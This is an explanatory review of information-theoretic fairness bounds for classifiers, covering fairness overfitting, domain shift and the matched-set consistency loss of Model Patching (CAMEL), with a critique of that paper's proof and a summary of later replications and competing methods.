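In tests on three datasets, with 20 training samples for each setting, the gap stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of trials, and the method returned a solution at least 90% of the time. Several competing methods, including the one by Gupta and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE was an exception. It restricts representations to a finite set of values, which avoids the problem of continuous codes. It also kept the gap small, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than the chosen limit.

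A certificate does not ensure that a representation is useful. On Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, Luo and colleagues varied how cautiously the algorithm predicted whether an encoder would pass. The algorithm never found a solution at the least cautious settings and always found one at the most cautious, where the resulting income predictions were no better than chance.

The 2025 certificate accounts for sampling error, but it still depends on the assumption that no other adversary could produce a larger gap. That assumption failed for the representations that Gupta and colleagues rescaled.

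### Fairness on new people

A model can treat groups more equally in its training data than among new people, even if the population hasn't changed. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS rearrest data, with and without fairness penalties, and measured how much the gap between men's and women's average predictions grew on new data. The gap grew with every method, especially when there was little training data. Compared with ordinary training, some fairness penalties made this increase slightly smaller and others made it larger, in some cases twice as large.

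They also prove a bound on the average increase. Let W be the trained model's weights, and V the inputs and group memberships in its training data. For n training examples, of which n_A and n_B come from each group, the increase is at most

√[ (n/2) · E[(1/(n_A+2) + 1/(n_B+2))²] · I(W;V) ]

I(W;V), unlike I(Ŷ;Z), measures how much the model's weights reveal about the people in its training data. If the weights don't depend on the training data, I(W;V) = 0 and the model cannot overfit.

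The formula also depends on the balance between the groups. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the weights carry one nat of information about them. On average, the gap can grow by at most 9 percentage points if each group has 500 people, and by at most 24 points if one group has 100 and the other has 900. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the combination of group and true label with the fewest examples, such as defaulters in group B.

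Neural networks have so many weights that I(W;V) is difficult to estimate and can be large enough to make the bound useless. Laakom and colleagues therefore also consider pairs of examples in which a coin toss decides which one goes into the training set. If the model's results reveal how the coins landed, the model has overfitted. Because the results are computed from the model's predictions, which are computed from its weights, the data-processing inequality implies that the results cannot reveal more about the coin tosses than the weights do, so the bound is tighter. On COMPAS, the bounds closely followed the measured increases.

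The role of group balance suggested a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, this reduced the gap between men and women on new data from 0.026 to 0.003 for a method that penalises the gap directly. For Prejudice Remover, which penalises an estimate of mutual information, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. Laakom and colleagues take these results as support for their theory. But they report the gap on new data, which could fall either because the model overfitted less or because it was fairer in training.

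### When the population changes

A larger sample from one population does not show how strong the dependence will be if the population changes. The lender in the earlier example approves 70% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. In a region where half of each group is salaried, both groups have an approval rate of 50% and I(Ŷ;Z) is zero. If the lender expands to a region where 75% of group A but only 25% of group B is salaried, the same rule approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and I(Ŷ;Z) rises to 0.020 nats.

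Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization*, analyse this problem for equalized odds. They assume that the training data come from several known domains, D, such as different regions, and that the model will then face a new one. They measure unfairness as the total variation distance between two groups' predictions, averaged over the true labels and all pairs of groups. With K_Y labels and K_Z groups, and p_min as the probability of the rarest combination of label and group, unfairness in the new domain is at most

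[ √(2 I(Ŷ;Z|Y,D)) + √(2 I(Ŷ;D|Y,Z)) ] / (K_Y K_Z p_min) + 2 × average shift

I(Ŷ;Z|Y,D) measures how much predictions depend on the group within the training domains. I(Ŷ;D|Y,Z) measures how much predictions vary between those domains for people with the same label and group. The average shift is the total variation distance between the new domain's inputs and the training inputs for people with the same label and group, averaged over all combinations of label and group.

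Suppose there are two labels and two groups, the rarest combination of label and group makes up 20% of the data, and both information quantities are 0.002 nats. Together, these quantities contribute 16 percentage points to the bound. An average shift of 0.1 adds another 20 points. Training can reduce the 16 points but not the shift, because the new domain is unknown during training.

For complex inputs, the shift can make the bound meaningless. Lian and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises facial expressions and is used on children under ten after training on other age groups. The distributions of photographs from the two populations might hardly overlap, so the total variation distance could be close to 1 and the bound close to 200 percentage points. In such a case, the bound is still a reason to reduce both information quantities during training, but it cannot certify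 fairness.

Their practical method penalises distance correlation, again without calculating these quantities, because mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional representations. Distance correlation is another measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent. Penalising it worked better in their experiments than using a neural estimator of mutual information, but a small distance correlation does not give a value in nats that could be used in the bound.

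A lender that has started lending in a new region can measure the approval gap there directly, without waiting to see who repays. With 500 applicants from each group, a 95% confidence interval would be the observed gap plus or minus about 6 percentage points.

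## How can predictions on matched examples bound a classifier's dependence?

An approval gap in a new region could come from the applicants' group membership or from any other difference between the groups. An analyst could rule out the other differences by giving the classifier the same application twice, changing only the group. *Model Patching*, by Goel and colleagues, applies this idea to image classifiers and gives a theorem for the usual case, in which the second version does not exist and a computer has to generate it. In that paper, Z is a feature of a photograph, such as its background, but the mathematics would be the same for people.

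The main example is a classifier that looks for cancer in photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, coloured bandages appear in 7,420 of 15,482 benign images and in none of the 1,843 malignant ones. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign, and may miss a cancer that has a bandage next to it. Some researchers have erased such markings from the training images by hand with Photoshop. This takes a lot of work and may be impossible when the difference between subgroups is hard to describe.

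### Matched sets

Here Y is the diagnosis and Z records whether the photograph shows a bandage. A matched set contains one example from each subgroup, alike in everything relevant to the class and different only in subgroup features. For a benign lesion, the set would be two photographs of the same lesion, one with a bandage and one without. We write [x] for the matched set that contains image x, and [X] for the matched set of a randomly chosen image.

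Goel and colleagues assume that every image belongs to exactly one matched set and that all the images in a set are equally likely. Within a class, the subgroup is then independent of the matched set, so knowing which lesion a photograph shows doesn't help predict whether it also shows a bandage. The set also determines the class, because all its images share a diagnosis.

They acknowledge in a footnote that training data usually violate this assumption. One of their datasets has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land but 184 of landbirds on water. The theorem therefore describes a test population in which each subgroup of a class is equally common, much as the equally weighted JSD describes a population with groups of equal size.

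A one-to-one match is also a strong assumption, because the same lesion could appear with a red bandage, a blue one or a larger one. Park, Efros and colleagues similarly argue that in image translation, one-to-one correspondence between two collections is often too restrictive. Averaging over the possible bandages would allow a many-to-one match, but it could hide a dependence. If the predicted probability of "benign" is 0.9 with a blue bandage, 0.3 with a red one and 0.6 with none, the average with a bandage is also 0.6.

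### Why matching is stricter than comparing within a class

Separation, measured by I(Ŷ;Z|Y), compares subgroups within a class. Matching compares them within each set, which gives I(Ŷ;Z|[X]). The chain rule relates the two. Within a class, the matched set and the prediction together carry the same information about the subgroup in either order:

I([X];Z|Y) + I(Ŷ;Z|[X],Y) = I(Ŷ;Z|Y) + I([X];Z|Ŷ,Y)

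The first term is zero because the subgroup and the matched set are independent within a class. In the second term, we can drop Y because the matched set already determines it. This leaves

I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) = I(Ŷ;Z|Y) + I([X];Z|Ŷ,Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Z|Y)

An upper bound on the dependence within matched sets is therefore also an upper bound on the violation of separation. The reverse is not true. The table gives a counterexample with two equally common types of benign lesion, listing the predicted probability that each is benign.

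| | With bandage | Without bandage |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Lesion 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Both subgroups have an average prediction of 0.75, so I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is zero. But the bandage changes each lesion's prediction by 30 percentage points, so I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) is positive.

If the subgroup and the matched set are not independent, the inequality can fail. Suppose raised benign lesions have bandages more often than flat ones, and a classifier ignores bandages but is more likely to call a raised lesion benign. Then I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) is zero but I(Ŷ;Z|Y) is positive. Similarly, the lender whose approval rates depended only on job type still approved more of group A.

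### The exact formula

Let f(x) be the model's score for image x. A matched set has k images, x₁ to x_k, one from each subgroup. Suppose we pick one image at random and sample a label from its score. Given the set, each subgroup has probability 1/k, and the label for subgroup z has distribution f(x_z).

This is the situation in which mutual information equals the JSD with equal weights. For this one set, the information that the label carries about the subgroup is therefore JSD(f(x₁), …, f(x_k)). Averaging over all matched sets gives

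I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) = E[JSD(f(x₁), …, f(x_k))]

For lesion 1, the two distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and their mixture is (0.75, 0.25). The entropy of the mixture is 0.562 nats, and the entropies of the two predictions are 0.325 and 0.673 nats, so

JSD = 0.562 − (0.325 + 0.673)/2 ≈ 0.063 nats,

or 0.091 bits. Lesion 2 gives the same value, so I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) is 0.063 nats for the pair of lesions. Pinsker's inequality would allow a gap of up to 36 percentage points at this value, compared with the true gap of 30.

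The formula assumes that the model samples its label from the score. Most classifiers instead choose the most probable class, which can change the information considerably. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, both versions of lesion 1 get the label "benign", so the labels carry no information about the subgroup. With scores of 0.51 and 0.49, the sampled labels carry only 0.0002 nats, but the most probable classes differ, so anyone who knows the matched set can identify the subgroup from the chosen label. A small positive value therefore does not guarantee consistent diagnoses, but a value of zero does, because the scores within every matched set must then be the same.

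The skin-cancer data have another limitation. No malignant image shows a bandage, so Goel and colleagues treat the malignant class as having no subgroups. Each malignant image is then alone in its matched set and contributes zero to the average. A classifier could therefore have I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) = 0 and still change its diagnosis when a bandage appears next to a malignant lesion, which is the most dangerous error.

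### Turning the formula into a training loss

If real matched sets were available, a developer could simply add their average JSD to the training loss. Goel and colleagues do this with generated images. For each training image x, a generative model produces one version per subgroup, x̃₁ to x̃_k. If m̃ is the average of the k predictions on these versions, the self-consistency loss is

L_s = (1/k) Σ_z KL(f(x̃_z)‖m̃)

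This is the JSD of the predictions on the generated images. A second term, the translation-consistency loss, compares the prediction on the original image with that average:

L_t = KL(f(x)‖m̃)

Its purpose is to make the classifier ignore artifacts that the generative model adds to every image. The consistency loss is half the sum of L_s and L_t, averaged over the training data. The developer multiplies this loss by a chosen strength, λ, and adds the result to an ordinary classification loss, which here emphasises the worst-performing subgroup in each class.

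Earlier methods also penalised inconsistent predictions, but for different purposes. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* to help classifiers withstand unforeseen image corruptions. They make two altered versions of each image with operations such as rotation, and penalise the JSD between the predictions for the original and the two altered versions. As they explain, this JSD is the information that a sampled label gives about which of the three predicted distributions it came from. But rotating a photograph leaves the bandage in it, so this information may have nothing to do with the subgroup.

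*Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduces UDA, a method for learning from unlabelled examples. UDA holds the prediction on the original example fixed and trains the prediction on an altered version to match it. The penalty is cross-entropy, which differs from KL(f(x)‖f(x̃)) only by a constant because the original prediction is fixed. This penalty is one-directional and does not compare two altered versions with each other.

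The table shows the three losses for an original image with a score of 0.9 and two altered versions of it. The UDA column adds the KL divergences for the two versions, as Goel and colleagues do. All values are in nats.

| Scores of the altered versions | L_s | Consistency loss, (L_s + L_t)/2 | AugMix loss | UDA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.226 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.453 |

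In the second row, the classifier's predictions are the same for both subgroups, but they respond to something the generative model changed in both versions. L_s is the only loss in the table that is zero here, because it measures just the differences between subgroups. Goel and colleagues also object that the AugMix loss gives the original image less weight as the number of subgroups grows. With nine generated versions, all scoring 0.6, the AugMix loss would fall from 0.054 to 0.021 nats, while their own loss would stay at 0.113.

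### Generating the missing examples

Goel and colleagues make the counterparts with CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN translates between two collections of images, such as horses and zebras, without needing matched pairs for training. It is a form of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In the skin-cancer example, one generator adds bandages and another removes them. Goel and colleagues typically train a separate CycleGAN for each class, so that it learns only the differences between that class's subgroups.

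A generator can fool the discriminator without producing a matched set. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many mappings produce images with the right overall distribution, and most of them pair the images in meaningless ways. For example, a generator could turn a photograph of one lesion into a realistic photograph of another. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises the generators if adding a bandage and then removing it does not restore the original image. An optional second loss penalises the bandage-adding generator for changing an image that already has a bandage.

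These losses rule out many bad mappings, but not all. If one generator replaces lesion 1 with lesion 2 and adds a bandage, and the other reverses both changes, the round trip restores every image perfectly.

### The bound for two subgroups

Suppose a matched set has two real images, x₁ and x₂, and their generated versions, x̃₁ and x̃₂. We want to bound the JSD between the predictions on the real images, but training can control only the JSD between the predictions on the generated ones.

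The square root of the JSD is a metric, as Briët and Harremoës also prove, so going from f(x₁) to f(x₂) through the two generated versions cannot be shorter than going directly:

√JSD(f(x₁),f(x₂)) ≤ √JSD(f(x₁),f(x̃₁)) + √JSD(f(x̃₁),f(x̃₂)) + √JSD(f(x̃₂),f(x₂))

Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.6 for the real images and 0.85 and 0.65 for the generated ones. The three square roots on the right are 0.054, 0.165 and 0.037. Their sum is 0.255, and squaring it gives a bound of 0.065 nats, just above the true value of 0.063.

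The middle term is √L_s, which the developer can compute. Each of the other two compares a real image with a generated image from the same subgroup, and at least one of the real images is normally missing. *Model Patching* therefore replaces the difference between predictions with the difference between images. Imagine a coin toss, W, that decides whether the classifier receives the real image or the generated one. The classifier sees only the image, so by the data-processing inequality its label cannot reveal more about W than the image does. In terms of the JSD,

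JSD(f(x_z),f(x̃_z)) ≤ JSD(x_z,x̃_z)

where the right-hand side compares the distributions of the images themselves.

The last step connects this quantity to the discriminator. Let D be a discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. For the best possible discriminator, D*,

JSD(real, generated) = ln 2 + ½E[ln D*(real)] + ½E[ln(1 − D*(generated))]

If the images are indistinguishable, D* is always ½ and the JSD is zero. If D* is always right, both averages are zero and the JSD is ln 2. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) traces this link to Goodfellow and colleagues' paper introducing GANs. The proof uses a discriminator that sees both images in a pair and estimates the probability that each is the original.

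Write G₁ and G₂ for these image divergences in the two subgroups. Squaring the sum of the three terms and averaging over the data gives the final inequality:

I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) ≤ E[(√L_s + √G₁ + √G₂)²]

If each term were 0.01 nats, for example, the bound would be 0.09 nats. L_t does not appear in it.

Goel and colleagues present this upper bound as an advantage over adversarial training, which reduces only a lower bound on the information. In a 2020 blog post about an earlier version of the method, *Automating the Art of Data Augmentation*, they write that the consistency loss "provably forces" the classifier to become invariant to subgroup-specific features.

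### Checks on the published proof

The objections that follow come from working through the proof and its appendix, not from a published critique.

With two equally likely subgroups, I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for any classifier. For a given matched set, the bound is therefore informative only if

√L_s + √G₁ + √G₂ < √(ln 2) ≈ 0.833

If the three terms are equal, each must be below 0.077 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits even the best discriminator to 70% accuracy in telling real images from generated ones. That limit rises to 79% if the classifier is perfectly consistent on the generated images, so that L_s is zero, and G₁ and G₂ are equal.

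Generated images cannot meet this requirement if G₁ and G₂ are computed for individual pairs, as they must be for the proof to hold. Once we fix the matched set, x₁ is one particular image, and an ordinary CycleGAN also produces one particular image, x̃₁. Two distributions that each put all their probability on a different image do not overlap, so their JSD is ln 2, even if the images differ only by an invisible change to one pixel. If both generated images differ from the real ones, the bound is at least (2√(ln 2))², or 2.77 nats, which is four times the largest possible value.

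Adding random noise to every image before classification would make the distributions overlap, but the noise needed would obliterate the images. Suppose a real and a generated colour image, each 128 by 128 pixels, differ by 0.01 in every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with L_s at zero, the noise would need a standard deviation above 1.5 for the bound to fall below ln 2.

Parts of the appendix suggest another reading, in which G_z compares all the real images in a subgroup with all the generated ones. G_z could then be small, but the inequality would no longer be true. For example, the CycleGAN might swap the two lesions from the earlier table whenever it adds or removes a bandage. Each subgroup's generated images would then have exactly the same distribution as its real ones, so G₁ and G₂ would be zero. The classifier gives lesion 1 with a bandage the same score, 0.9, as its supposed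 counterpart, lesion 2 without one. The other pair also has equal scores, so L_s would be zero too. The right-hand side of the inequality would therefore be zero, while I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) is 0.063 nats.

Even on this reading, the JSD may not be small for real GANs. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove that if two collections of images each lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and the surfaces don't align perfectly, the JSD between the collections is exactly ln 2, however close the surfaces are. In an experiment, they trained a GAN for up to 25 passes through the data, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked remarkably good.

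The appendix of *Model Patching* is also inconsistent about what the discriminator loss is. For the best discriminator, its three versions have these values:

| Where the loss appears | Value | Possible range in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the paired discriminator | 2 · JSD − ln 2 | −0.693 to 0.693 |
| Lemma linking the loss to the JSD | JSD − ln 2 | −0.693 to 0 |
| Final proof | JSD | 0 to 0.693 |

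The proof takes the square root of the loss, which is impossible for the negative values in the first two versions. Arjovsky and Bottou give 2 · JSD − 2 ln 2 for the usual GAN loss, which is twice the lemma's value, so the lemma itself is correct. Adding ln 2 to the lemma's loss fixes the error, and the formulas in the previous section include this correction.

A more serious gap is that training did not minimise the loss in the proof. Goel and colleagues used CycleGAN with its default settings. Its cycle-consistency loss is the L1 distance between images, which adds up the differences between pixels. Its discriminators use a squared-error loss and take single images, not pairs. Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the L1 distance in the cycle loss with a discriminator, but saw no improvement. The cycle loss also compares an original image with the result of translating it to the other group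 and back, whereas G_z compares a real member of a matched set with its generated version. A small L1 distance limits the change in predictions only if the classifier's output varies slowly with the pixels, and the theorem does not assume this.

Using the correct loss would still not produce a certificate. The formula requires the best possible discriminator, and any other gives a value that is too low. A trained discriminator therefore provides only a lower bound on G₁ and G₂, while an upper bound on I(Ŷ;Z|[X]) requires an upper bound on them. Goel and colleagues identify the same weakness in adversarial training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns more generally that a theorem about an ideal GAN objective does not show that practical training is stable.

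The theorem does not give a usable upper bound on the dependence of a classifier trained with CycleGAN images. The consistency loss may still make the classifier less sensitive to bandages, even without a proof that it will.

### Using true matched sets

None of these objections affects the exact formula. An analyst who has true matched sets needs neither a discriminator nor G₁ and G₂. The average JSD of the predictions equals I(Ŷ;Z|[X]), and under the independence assumption it is also an upper bound on I(Ŷ;Z|Y).

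The average JSD is also easier to estimate than most of the quantities in the previous section. The model outputs its class probabilities, so the analyst can calculate the JSD for each set without counting labels, and the average over a random sample of sets has no upward bias. With two subgroups, each value lies between 0 and ln 2, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, the true average is at most 0.027 nats above the observed one with 95% confidence.

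True matched sets exist when someone controls the feature that separates the subgroups. In one dataset that Goel and colleagues use, a program draws a zigzag line over images of handwritten digits, so the same program could make an exact counterpart for any clean digit. For skin lesions, a clinician could take photographs before and after removing a bandage. It is easier to paste a bandage onto an existing photograph, as Goel and colleagues did with malignant lesions to make test images. But a classifier might react to the edges of the pasted area, and the measured dependence would then combine the effects of the bandage and the editing.

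For many other features, nobody can produce an exact match. *RealPatch* (Romiti, Inskip and colleagues, 2022) uses real images that are only similar. The paper notes that GANs can fail to converge or can generate the same few images repeatedly, and work poorly when there are many classes with few examples each. The method converts each image into a list of features with a pretrained network, then uses these features to estimate how likely the image is to belong to each subgroup. It discards images whose subgroup is too easy to predict. It pairs each remaining image with the one in the opposite subgroup that has the closest features, provided that their estimated probabilities are also close. It then applies the same JSD penalty to the predictions on each pair.

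This avoids the artifacts of generated images, but two similar photographs usually still show different lesions or different people. Let x₁ be a real image, x₂ its true counterpart and x₂′ the similar image that the method finds. By the triangle inequality,

√JSD(f(x₁),f(x₂)) ≤ √JSD(f(x₁),f(x₂′)) + √JSD(f(x₂′),f(x₂))

Training reduces the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between the predictions on two similar images from the same subgroup, and the analyst cannot measure it without the true counterpart. It is small if the classifier responds similarly to similar lesions, which is an assumption about both the classifier and the features used for matching. The penalty also does not apply to the discarded images, whose other features are the most closely tied to the subgroup.

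## Did matched examples make classifiers less dependent on subgroups in experiments?

In 2020, Goel and colleagues tested their consistency loss on four image datasets. In each, a feature that should not matter predicts the class well in the training data.

| Dataset | Class | Subgroups | Rare combinations in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Even or odd | Clean, or with a zigzag line | 100 even digits with a zigzag and 100 clean odd digits, out of 20,000 |
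| CelebA (celebrity faces) | Blonde or not | Women and men | 4,054 non-blonde women and 1,387 blonde men, out of 95,195 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Benign or malignant | With or without a bandage | No malignant lesions with a bandage, out of 17,325 |

Some of this imbalance is artificial. Goel and colleagues discarded 94% of the non-blonde women in CelebA's training set, so that most non-blonde people were men, just as most blonde people were women. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds.

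Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a network can do well by learning to recognise the background instead of the bird. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the subgroup where it is highest. On the digits only, Goel and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns to defeat an auditor.

The paper's own method, CAMEL (CycleGAN Augmented Model Patching), combines the consistency loss on CycleGAN counterparts with a version of worst-group training that selects the worst subgroup within each class. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst subgroup, averaged over three runs.

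| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.47 | 93.31 | 97.77 |
| CelebA | 62.22 | 82.20 | 83.90 |
| Waterbirds | 72.71 | 83.81 | 89.12 |
| ISIC | 65.59 | 64.97 | 77.45 |

On Waterbirds, the ordinary classifier recognised 99% of landbirds on land but only 75% of those on water. With CAMEL, both figures were between 90% and 91%. We can use the published accuracies for all four subgroups to calculate I(Ŷ;Z|Y), the information that the predicted label gives about the background among birds of the same class. It fell from 0.070 nats with ordinary training to 0.012 with Group DRO and less than 0.0001 with CAMEL. This is good evidence that CAMEL came close to separation, but only true matched pairs could show whether individual birds kept the same label when their background changed.

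CAMEL's advantage over Group DRO was much smaller on CelebA, at 1.7 percentage points. Both methods did worst on blonde men, and the test set has 180 of them, so the difference amounts to about three photographs.

The skin-cancer result is harder to interpret. CAMEL identified 79% of the malignant lesions in the test set, compared with 66% for ordinary training. However, the two classifiers had the same AUROC, about 92.5%. AUROC is the probability that a random malignant lesion gets a higher malignancy score than a random benign one. A classifier can catch more cancers by calling more lesions malignant, even if it ranks them no better, so lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold might have raised its detection rate as much.

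On the other hand, a bandage is a reliable sign of a benign lesion in this test set. If CAMEL stopped using bandages and kept the same AUROC, it must use other evidence instead. Goel and colleagues checked this by pasting bandages onto malignant images. They illustrate the result with heat maps, in which the ordinary classifier responds to the bandage and CAMEL responds to the lesion.

### Information in the features and in the labels

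On the digits, Goel and colleagues also estimated how much each network revealed about the zigzag. They trained a small predictor to identify the subgroup from the network's final feature layer, without changing the network. The estimate is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, minus the predictor's cross-entropy. The last column below gives I(Ŷ;Z|Y) for the labels the networks chose, calculated from the published accuracies.

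| Training method | Estimate from the features (nats) | Information in the labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| Adversarial | 0.69 | 0.034 |
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| CAMEL | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

The estimate of 0.02 for CAMEL is a lower bound, because a better predictor might have found more. It also measures features rather than predictions, and the two can differ greatly. For example, the ordinary network's features reveal almost everything about the zigzag, but its predicted labels reveal very little. The figures for predicted labels come from accuracies averaged over three runs, which can hide differences that cancel out between runs.

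The adversarial result may not be a fair test of that method. Goel and colleagues tried both positive and negative weights for the auditor's loss, although one of the two signs must reward the network for revealing the subgroup. They selected −0.1.

They did not evaluate the bound in their theorem. They also did not report the average Jensen-Shannon divergence on true matched pairs, although the program that draws the zigzags could have produced those pairs.

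### Which part of the method helped?

CAMEL differs from Group DRO by using generated images, a consistency loss and a different worst-group loss. To find out which of these differences mattered, Goel and colleagues replaced parts of the method in experiments on Waterbirds. The next table shows worst-subgroup accuracy for different sources of image pairs and different strengths, λ, of the consistency loss.

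| Images that should get the same prediction | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from different subgroups of a class | 74.22 | 71.88 | 74.22 |
| Ordinary alterations, such as rotation and colour changes | 87.50 | 88.54 | 79.17 |
| CycleGAN counterparts | 82.03 | 83.33 | 89.06 |
| CycleGAN counterparts with ordinary alterations | 89.06 | 90.62 | 53.45 |

Random pairing did badly at every strength. Two random landbirds differ in much more than their background, so forcing their predictions to be similar also suppresses useful differences. Only CycleGAN counterparts gave their best results at the highest strength, as would be expected from the theory if they differ only in background.

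But ordinary alterations reached 88.54% at their best strength, half a point below CAMEL's best result. Alterations such as rotation do not change a photograph's background from land to water, so most of the benefit cannot depend on matching across subgroups. Consistency training probably helps by stopping the network from memorising the few images in the rare subgroups. Goel and colleagues found that it greatly reduced overfitting on the 184 images of landbirds on water.

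The exact form of the loss mattered less. Using the AugMix loss instead lowered worst-subgroup accuracy by 2.5 points, and using the UDA loss lowered it by 0.8 points. Adding CycleGAN images to ordinary training gave a worst-subgroup accuracy of 76.88%, about four points better than ordinary training alone and 12 points worse than CAMEL.

These comparisons leave out the within-class version of worst-group training on its own. Romiti and colleagues tested it as a baseline for RealPatch, which matches similar real images. It reached 83.11% on Waterbirds, compared with 66.88% for ordinary training. Adding the consistency loss on matched real images raised this to 84.44%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. On CelebA, the consistency loss added 1.9 points to the baseline's 82.96%. On both datasets, the worst-group loss accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary training.

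### Replication and later scores

Romiti and colleagues also re-ran CAMEL with the original code. They used new random splits of the data, whereas Goel and colleagues used one split and varied only the random starting point. The original procedure was not entirely clear, so Romiti and colleagues report two versions, one from the end of training and one from when the accuracy gap between subgroups was smallest on validation data. Standard deviations over three runs are in brackets.

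| Dataset | Original result | Re-run, end of training | Re-run, best point on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.12 (0.36) | 68.12 (6.93) | 76.82 (18.0) |
| CelebA | 83.90 (1.31) | 57.96 (3.55) | 81.48 (3.94) |

The CelebA result roughly held up with a carefully chosen stopping point, but the Waterbirds result did not, possibly because of the generated images. For Waterbirds, Goel and colleagues had as few as 56 images per background to train a CycleGAN. Romiti and colleagues found that CycleGAN often erased the bird when changing the background from land to water. The consistency loss then penalizes the classifier for changing its prediction when the bird is missing, which trains it to ignore birds.

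In another experiment, Romiti and colleagues used photographs of people performing 211 activities. They measured dependence by having an auditor guess each person's gender from the activities that a model predicted. The auditor was right 76.8% of the time. Training the model on matched images of men and women reduced this to 68.8%. Balancing the numbers of men and women for each activity reduced it only to 74.8% and lowered precision more. Matching therefore removed some dependence that balancing did not, at least as far as this auditor could detect.

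CAMEL's original lead over Group DRO on Waterbirds looks less impressive given Group DRO's later scores. *Model Patching* reports 83.8% for Group DRO, but *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6%, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) cites 91.4%. Part of the difference comes from image preparation. *Model Patching* kept the whole photograph, while the usual procedure crops out some of the background, which makes the task easier. Its CelebA scores are not comparable with later ones either, because it left out some of the non-blonde women, and later work generally keeps them all.

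A simpler method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has since done better on Waterbirds. It trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each subgroup. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* cites worst-subgroup accuracies for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The ordinary network's features must therefore already contain enough information about the bird, and much of the problem lies in how the last layer uses them.

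High scores on the standard test may not carry over to other data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the smallest Waterbirds subgroup, and worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most existing methods.

### Counterexamples from diffusion models

Most of the newer generative methods replace CycleGAN with a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description. They also tend to add the generated images to the training data as examples of rare combinations, whereas CAMEL trains the classifier to make the same prediction on an image and its counterpart.

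*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) presents DDB, a method that starts with an image from a common combination of class and background, such as a landbird on land. It uses a segmentation model to find the bird and a diffusion model to replace it with a waterbird. The two images share a background but belong to different classes, so they are not a matched set in the sense of *Model Patching*, and a classifier should not make the same prediction on both. DDB discards a generated image if the original classifier's response suggests that the replacement failed.

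*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters each class's images by visual similarity instead of using pairs. It assumes that images with the same background will tend to fall in the same cluster. A diffusion model then generates extra images, mostly for the rare clusters. On Waterbirds, adding these images raised worst-subgroup accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, similar to the four-point gain from adding CycleGAN images in 2020. The full method reached 89.5% because it also retrained the last layer on a synthetic set balanced across clusters.

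Diffusion models also generate faulty images. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) fine-tunes a separate model for each cluster within a known subgroup. On a dataset with few pictures of girls, this method often produced greyscale or irrelevant images when prompted for girls.

*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) is the closest successor to CAMEL's use of pairs. It generates a version of a chest X-ray as it might look if the patient were of the other sex, then trains an encoder to give the two versions similar representations. Pneumonia detection improved across subgroups in every dataset tested, for most amounts of labelled training data. This is encouraging for matched examples, but the paper measured diagnostic performance, not how much the representation revealed about sex.

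### Do later methods still need subgroup labels or matched examples?

Most methods that score high on Waterbirds do not compare matched examples, and some no longer need subgroup labels. The scores below are worst-subgroup accuracies from different papers, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Subgroup labels | Matched examples | Waterbirds | Standard CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
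| CAMEL | Training and validation | Generated | 89.1 | – |
| RealPatch | Training and validation | Similar real images | 84.4 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | None | 81.0–91.4 | 88.9–89.3 |
| DFR | A balanced validation set | None | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| DDB | Validation | None | 93.0 | 85.8 |
| SAGE | None | None | 89.5 | 85.7 |

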